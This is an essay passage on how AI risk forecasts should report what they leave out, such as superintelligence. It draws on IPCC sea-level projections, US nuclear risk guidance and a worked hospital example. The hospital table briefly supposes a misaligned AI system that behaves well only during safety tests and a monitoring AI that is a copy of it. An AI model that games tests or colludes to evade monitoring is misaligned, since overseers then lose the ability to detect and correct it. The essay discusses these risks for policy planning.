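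The alternative is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from whatever goes wrong. Backups and well-protected computers are useful whether an attack comes from a teenager, a hostile state or a rogue AI system. In its 2026 guidance, the UK Government similarly tells departments to look for actions that help in several scenarios. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably spread slowly enough for societies to adapt has good reason to focus mainly on resilience.

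The crowding-out argument is strongest when the same people would do both jobs. Its weak point is that present-day precautions prepare for only some future risks. Resilience depends on people noticing the damage and still having the ability and time to fix it, and each of these can fail.

In Take-Off, nobody notices the problem because the incidents look unrelated and the repairs seem to work. If people depend too much on AI, they may notice a failure but no longer know how to do the work themselves. During an intelligence explosion, they may not have time to respond. People can't recover from extinction, so only prevention helps against the very worst outcomes.

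### Testing both arguments on a hospital system

Suppose a health department is deciding whether to let one AI system book appointments, allocate beds and order medicines for every hospital in the country. It has several ordinary precautions to choose from, and it can check how each would work in a future where AI progress slows and in Take-Off:

| Precaution | If AI progress slows | In Take-Off |
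| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff approve the system's decisions | They catch many of its mistakes | They approve decisions they can't understand |
| Another AI system watches for cyberattacks | It stops many attacks | It may be a copy of the misaligned system |
| Safety tests before each update | They find most faults | The system may behave well only during tests |
| Paper records, and staff who can work without AI | They keep hospitals open after a failure | They help, as long as power and supplies still work |

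The last precaution does best. It is also the one a department is most likely to cut to save money, because it looks wasteful in every year when nothing goes wrong. This supports the case for resilience, but only for a kind the department might not have chosen if it had left out Take-Off.

The department could also guard against misalignment by limiting what the system can do by itself and buying the monitoring software from a company that uses a different AI model. Suppose this costs £10 million, and the money has to come out of cybersecurity, where it would have cut the chance of a £1 billion failure by one percentage point. Moving the money then does £10 million of expected harm, which is the crowding out that critics worry about.

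Suppose that a misaligned system would do £20 billion of damage, and that the new precaution would halve the chance of this from p to 0.5 × p. The precaution is worth more than the lost cybersecurity if 0.5 × p × £20 billion is greater than £10 million, which means p must be above 0.1 percent. Cancelling the project would prevent the damage completely, but if the project would save the health service £5 billion, cancelling it is worthwhile only when p is above 25 percent.

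These numbers are invented, but they show that both sides are partly right. The critics are right that spending on misalignment can leave hospitals more exposed to ordinary attacks, and that a frightening scenario isn't enough to justify a drastic response. But in this example, anyone who puts p between 0.1 and 25 percent should buy the cheap precaution and keep the project. A department that left Take-Off out of its assessment would take neither the precaution nor the drastic response. If it included Take-Off, it would still need a rough estimate of p, which the 2026 scenarios can't provide.

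## How can a forecast report what it leaves out?

Climate scientists and nuclear engineers also publish risk estimates that they know leave out something important. Both fields have spent decades working out how to tell readers about such gaps, and climate science shows that readers can easily miss the warning.

### Sea-level rise without the fast-moving ice

In 2007 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a table of how far the sea might rise by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, under six scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. The range was 0.18 to 0.38 metres in the lowest scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 metres in the highest. In the heading above the figures, the IPCC warned that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

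An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at its surface or when its glaciers slide into the sea faster, for example after the floating ice that holds them back breaks up. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that "models do not yet exist" for key processes that could cause large, rapid changes. In the table, the IPCC assumed that the ice would keep flowing as it had between 1993 and 2003.

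In the text under the table in its *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC roughly estimated how much this assumption might matter. If the extra ice flow grew in step with global temperature, the top of each range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. The IPCC added that "larger values cannot be excluded", and that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper limit. The recent speed-up might also be temporary, but the IPCC calculated that this would lower the projections by only 0.02 metres. So leaving out changes in ice flow could make the projections much too low, but only slightly too high.

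Many journalists missed this. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, complained that articles had treated the table as good news because the IPCC's previous report, in 2001, had gone up to 0.88 metres. But the older figure included an allowance for uncertainty about Greenland's ice, ran to 2100 instead of about 2095, and came from a wider statistical interval. Compared like for like, the projections had barely changed. Scientists had taken the ice allowance out of the range because they had become less sure about the ice, and this made the worst case look better.

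The same post shows why 59 centimetres was not the worst case. Faster ice flow could add 20 centimetres or more, and the hottest outcomes, which the sea-level figures also left out, could add about 15. Together these would raise the total to about 94 centimetres. The sea had also risen about 50 percent faster between 1961 and 2003 than the models calculated.

Some official readers were more careful. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Future Sea Level Changes* gave the range of 18 to 59 centimetres, but added that the upper figures would be 48 to 79 centimetres if ice flow increased with temperature. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* redrew the projections as a dark blue bar, with a light blue bar on top for the ice contribution they had left out.

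Planners often need something simpler than either of these. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, describe how information loses detail as it passes from researchers to the IPCC, then to regional assessments, and finally to building codes and land-use plans, which often use only a few numbers. They also point out that figures and tables get more attention than the text around them. A town could therefore have built its sea wall too low because of the 59-centimetre figure without anyone lying to it, though this doesn't prove that any town did.

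A planner who looks only at a table of numbers also can't tell why something is missing from it. The first three IPCC reports left rapid changes in the ice sheets out of their tables because the IPCC thought a large contribution to sea level rise from Antarctica was unlikely within a century. The 2007 report left them out because nobody could estimate how much they would contribute.

The German delegation at the 2007 meeting, which included the RealClimate post's author, proposed taking ice flow out of the table entirely. The ranges still included a small amount for it, about 3 centimetres in the highest scenario, assuming the flow would stay constant. The delegation argued that this mixed a guess with much better estimates. The proposal found no support, partly because the IPCC's authors couldn't recalculate the ranges quickly. Rejecting it seems like a mistake, because readers can add a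 missing risk to a forecast only if the forecast doesn't already include part of it.

### A separate storyline in 2021

The IPCC's next report included faster ice flow, and its projections rose. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea Level Rise* (2013) notes that better modelling of melting and of warming water also contributed to the increase.

By 2021 scientists had several methods for estimating how much ice Antarctica might lose, and the methods gave different answers. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the IPCC's 2021 report, explain that the IPCC reported the range from the lowest answer to the highest, so readers could see from a wide range that the methods disagreed. Suppose one method gives an 83 percent chance that the sea will rise by less than 0.8 metres, and another gives the same chance for less than 1.6 metres. The range would run from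 0.8 to 1.6 metres, whereas an average of 1.2 metres would hide the disagreement. The IPCC reported one range for the methods in which it had medium confidence and another, with lower confidence, for a wider set that included experts' judgements and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse.

The IPCC's main projections are for the sea to rise by 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100, depending on emissions and how the ice responds (Antarctic Environments Portal). It also described a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline for very high emissions, in which the sea rises by almost 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 (RealClimate, 2021). The IPCC says it cannot rule this outcome out.

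The storyline gives heights for sea level rise but no probability. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* explains that scientists know larger rises are possible but can't currently say how likely they are, so "low-likelihood" is an odd name for the storyline. But an engineer can use the heights to check whether a flood barrier would survive a rise of 2 metres, which would be impossible with only the words "larger values cannot be excluded".

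### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and calculate how likely the safety systems are to fail after each one. Such a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) always leaves something out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out what a plant's operator should do about this. The document, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is better known as NUREG-1855.

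Engineers know about some of the missing risks that cause completeness uncertainty. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its engineers may have skipped a rare kind of fire to save time. Other risks are missing because nobody has thought of them. Superintelligence is a known omission, so a forecaster can't excuse leaving it out by saying that nobody could have foreseen it.

An operator who wants to change how a plant runs can extend the model to cover a known omission. If that is too difficult, Drouin and colleagues allow several alternatives.

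One method is screening, which means showing that an omission is too small to matter. Sometimes this takes no calculation, as when the risk analysis for a nuclear plant in the middle of a desert leaves out avalanches. Otherwise the operator has to meet numerical limits. For example, each omitted chain of events that could lead to an accident should contribute less than 1 percent of the core damage risk from its type of hazard, and all the omitted chains together should contribute less than 5 percent. Without the combined limit, someone could split 20 percent of the risk into 40 pieces of 0.5 percent each and leave out all of them.

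Bounding is more pessimistic. The operator assumes the worst credible outcome and a frequency at the high end of what is plausible, then checks whether the plant still meets the safety guidelines. An engineer might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. But the analysis has to cover the whole range of possibilities. An analysis that covers only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide isn't a bound, because a smaller or larger break could be worse.

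The operator can also limit the decision to one that the omission doesn't affect. If a plant's model leaves out fires, for example, the operator can still use it to justify a change, as long as the change doesn't affect any equipment that protects against fires.

Drouin and colleagues expect a more convincing argument for an omission when the estimated risk is close to the safety guideline, because even a small omitted risk could put the total above it. If the operator can't justify an omission, the NRC can reject the application. None of these methods works for risks that nobody has thought of, so the guidance relies on safety margins for those, such as making equipment stronger than the calculations require.

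### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate scientists and nuclear engineers have physical knowledge of what they leave out, even when they can't model it fully. In 2007 nobody could predict how fast the ice sheets would flow, but scientists had measured their recent speed and knew that Greenland held enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres and West Antarctica enough for about 6. They also had evidence that 125,000 years ago, when the polar regions had less ice, the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and simulate fires, although Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted method for some risks, such as those from ageing equipment or bad management.

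Economists have equations for the feedback loop that could lead to superintelligence, but they disagree about the most important inputs, and there has never been an intelligence explosion to check the results against. No measurement limits the possible damage from superintelligence the way the amount of ice limits sea-level rise. To set an upper limit on the risk, a forecaster would have to assume that superintelligence would certainly cause a catastrophe. That limit is valid but often very high.

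AI forecasters also don't have a regulator that can send a forecast back. So they can't copy the nuclear and climate figures, but they can use the same methods those fields use to report what their estimates leave out.

### An example headline

Suppose a research group publishes a report with the headline "AI will raise catastrophic risk by 0.5% by 2035". The headline would be unclear even if the group had left nothing out. If the risk is otherwise 2 percent, a rise "by 0.5%" could mean 2.01 percent or 2.5 percent. Readers also can't tell from the headline what counts as a catastrophe, or whether the group subtracted disasters that AI might prevent.

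Suppose the report itself answers these questions. The group estimates a 0.5 percent chance that AI causes a disaster that kills at least a million people by the end of 2035, assuming that superintelligence doesn't arrive by then. It hasn't subtracted anything. The group could tell readers about the assumption in at least five ways, all of which have drawbacks.

### State the condition in the headline

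> Without superintelligence, AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035

This remedy takes the least work, since it adds only four words to the original and the group doesn't have to estimate anything new. Readers can also see which decisions the number suits. A hospital could use it to plan for ordinary cyberattacks, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to regulate companies that are trying to build superintelligence. This is much like limiting the decision in the nuclear example.

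The main drawback is that some readers will mistake the assumption for a prediction. Someone who sees "without superintelligence" in a serious report may conclude that serious people don't expect it. Others will skip the condition, as journalists skipped the heading on the IPCC's table.

The group also has to be strict about what the condition means. Setting aside every future with superintelligence can lower the estimate of ordinary risks too, as in the earlier cyberattack example. If a member adds 0.1 percentage points "for superintelligence, just in case", the headline is no longer true, and readers have the same problem as with the IPCC's 3 centimetres of ice.

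### Publish the chance that the future falls outside the forecast

> AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, not counting a 3% chance that superintelligence arrives

The second number lets readers put bounds on the total risk, even though the group hasn't said how dangerous superintelligence would be. If superintelligence never caused a catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.5 percent. If it always did, the total would be 3 percentage points higher, or about 3.5 percent. Readers can choose a figure in that range based on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be.

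The group's members may not agree on 3 percent. Suppose one of them says 0.1 percent, another says 3 and another says 15:

| Chance of superintelligence by 2035 | Lowest possible total risk | Highest possible total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 15.4% |

Their average is about 6 percent, a figure none of them believes. It would be better to follow the IPCC's approach and publish the full range, from 0.1 to 15 percent. Readers would then see that the group's main disagreement is about something the 0.5 percent figure leaves out, though the wide range may look embarrassing.

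The drawback of this remedy is that the group has to defend a number with very little evidence behind it, and what happens by 2035 will show little about whether 3 percent was a good estimate. Reciprocal scoring could reward careful work in the meantime, but it might also reward forecasters for sharing the same mistake.

Newspapers might also report the wrong number, because a false headline such as "Experts see 3% chance of AI catastrophe" would be more exciting than the group's own.

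### Leave the top category open

> AI has at least a 0.48% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035

The 0.5 percent estimate is conditional on superintelligence not arriving, so it isn't a lower bound on the total risk. For a lower bound, the group has to use the joint probability that superintelligence doesn't arrive and the forecast event happens. If superintelligence has a 3 percent chance of arriving, that probability is 0.97 × 0.5 percent, or 0.485 percent.

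An open-ended top category is more useful in a survey or a rating scale. A growth question could end with "more than 30 percent a year" instead of "20 to 30 percent", and a capability scale could end with "human level or above". Forecasters should leave the bottom open too, so that people who expect AI to stop improving have an answer to choose. Otherwise they leave out cases at the low end, like an engineer who checks only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide.

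An open-ended category doesn't record how far beyond its limit a forecast goes. Suppose a tenth of the people in a survey choose "more than 30 percent" growth. If they mean 31 percent, they add 3.1 percentage points to the group's average, but if they mean 300 percent, they add 30. The researchers can fix this by asking anyone who chooses the top option to give a number.

Readers can also easily ignore the words "at least" in a headline. Many forecasters use them out of caution, and readers may assume the true figure is only slightly higher. A lower bound of 0.48 percent would be true but very misleading if the group privately believed the total was closer to 5 percent.

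### Describe the excluded scenario without a number

> AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, and we can't rule out a worse one from superintelligence

A group of forecasters can describe an important superintelligence scenario without saying how likely it is, as the IPCC does with its storylines. This makes the most sense when the group's estimates for superintelligence differ so much that even a range would be almost meaningless.

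Saying that an outcome can't be ruled out isn't useful on its own, because that is true of nearly everything, including an asteroid strike next week. The IPCC's statement about sea-level rise is useful because it gives how high the water might rise and by when. An AI storyline needs similar details. It might describe a company whose AI systems go from helping with research to doing all of it within six months, and a government that finds out two months before the end of that period. A department could then check whether it could pass an emergency rule or disconnect an essential service in two months.

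Without a probability, analysts can't include the storyline in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Kopp and colleagues recommend looking instead for plans that work reasonably well across many possible futures. This approach suits cheap precautions better than expensive ones, which are usually hard to justify without some idea of the odds, as in the hospital example.

A forecasting group can also use a storyline as an excuse not to give a probability. If all its members think the chance of superintelligence by 2035 is between 1 and 10 percent, the group should report that range.

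### Name the signs that would make the forecast expire

> AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, as long as AI research stays below twice its 2026 speed

Nuclear plant operators use a similar method when nobody can predict the effect of a change. Drouin and colleagues give the example of relaxing the special quality rules for some safety equipment. There is no agreed model of how much more often the equipment would then fail. So the operator assumes that failures will increase by a certain factor, shows that the plant would still be safe, and monitors the equipment to check that the real increase isn't larger.

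The research group could do the same. It might calculate that its 0.5 percent estimate holds if AI makes AI research up to twice as fast, and promise to withdraw the forecast if the speed-up passes that point. Since outsiders can't easily measure the speed of research inside a company, the group would also need signs it can observe. For example, AI systems might improve as much in six months on a fixed set of tests as they did in the previous two years, or a company might report crossing its own threshold for automated research.

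An expiry date for an AI forecast only works if the signs that trigger it appear early enough. Drouin and colleagues discuss plants that post a "fire watch", a person who looks for fires while a protective barrier is out of use. This helps against fires that grow slowly, but not against a powerful electrical arc that does its damage at once. Similarly, if AI research speeds up too quickly, the forecast may expire after people have already made decisions that relied on it.

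False alarms are another problem. Suppose the group watches five signs, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of giving a false alarm. If the signs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over nine years is 1 − 0.98^45, or about 60 percent. Waiting for two signs would reduce this chance but delay a real warning.

Someone also has to keep checking whether the forecast has expired. Research groups lose funding and move on to other projects, while people go on citing their old reports. It would help to name a person or organisation responsible for the checks, and a date after which the forecast expires even if nobody has checked. Users can also plan for the forecast's expiry. In coastal planning, Kopp and colleagues describe "adaptation pathways", in which planners start with measures they are unlikely to regret and decide in advance what to do as the sea approaches certain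 levels. A government that relied on the 0.5 percent figure could similarly decide now which rules it would tighten if the forecast expired.

### Which words will survive?

The group can combine several of these remedies:

> Without superintelligence, AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035. Our estimates of the chance that superintelligence arrives by then range from 0.1% to 15%, and we have not estimated how dangerous it would be. We will withdraw this forecast if AI makes AI research twice as fast as it was in 2026.

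This is much better than the original, but it's too long for a headline, and most people who repeat it will shorten it. The group should therefore put the condition in the first sentence, before the number, so that a reader who sees only that sentence still learns what the forecast leaves out. Anyone short of space would probably cut a condition that came at the end.

The group can't stop a newspaper from printing "0.5%" alone, but it can make sure the number never appears alone in its own title, summary, charts or press release. The IPCC put its clearest warning in a column heading and the details in the text below, and journalists still reported the 59 centimetres and omitted the rest.
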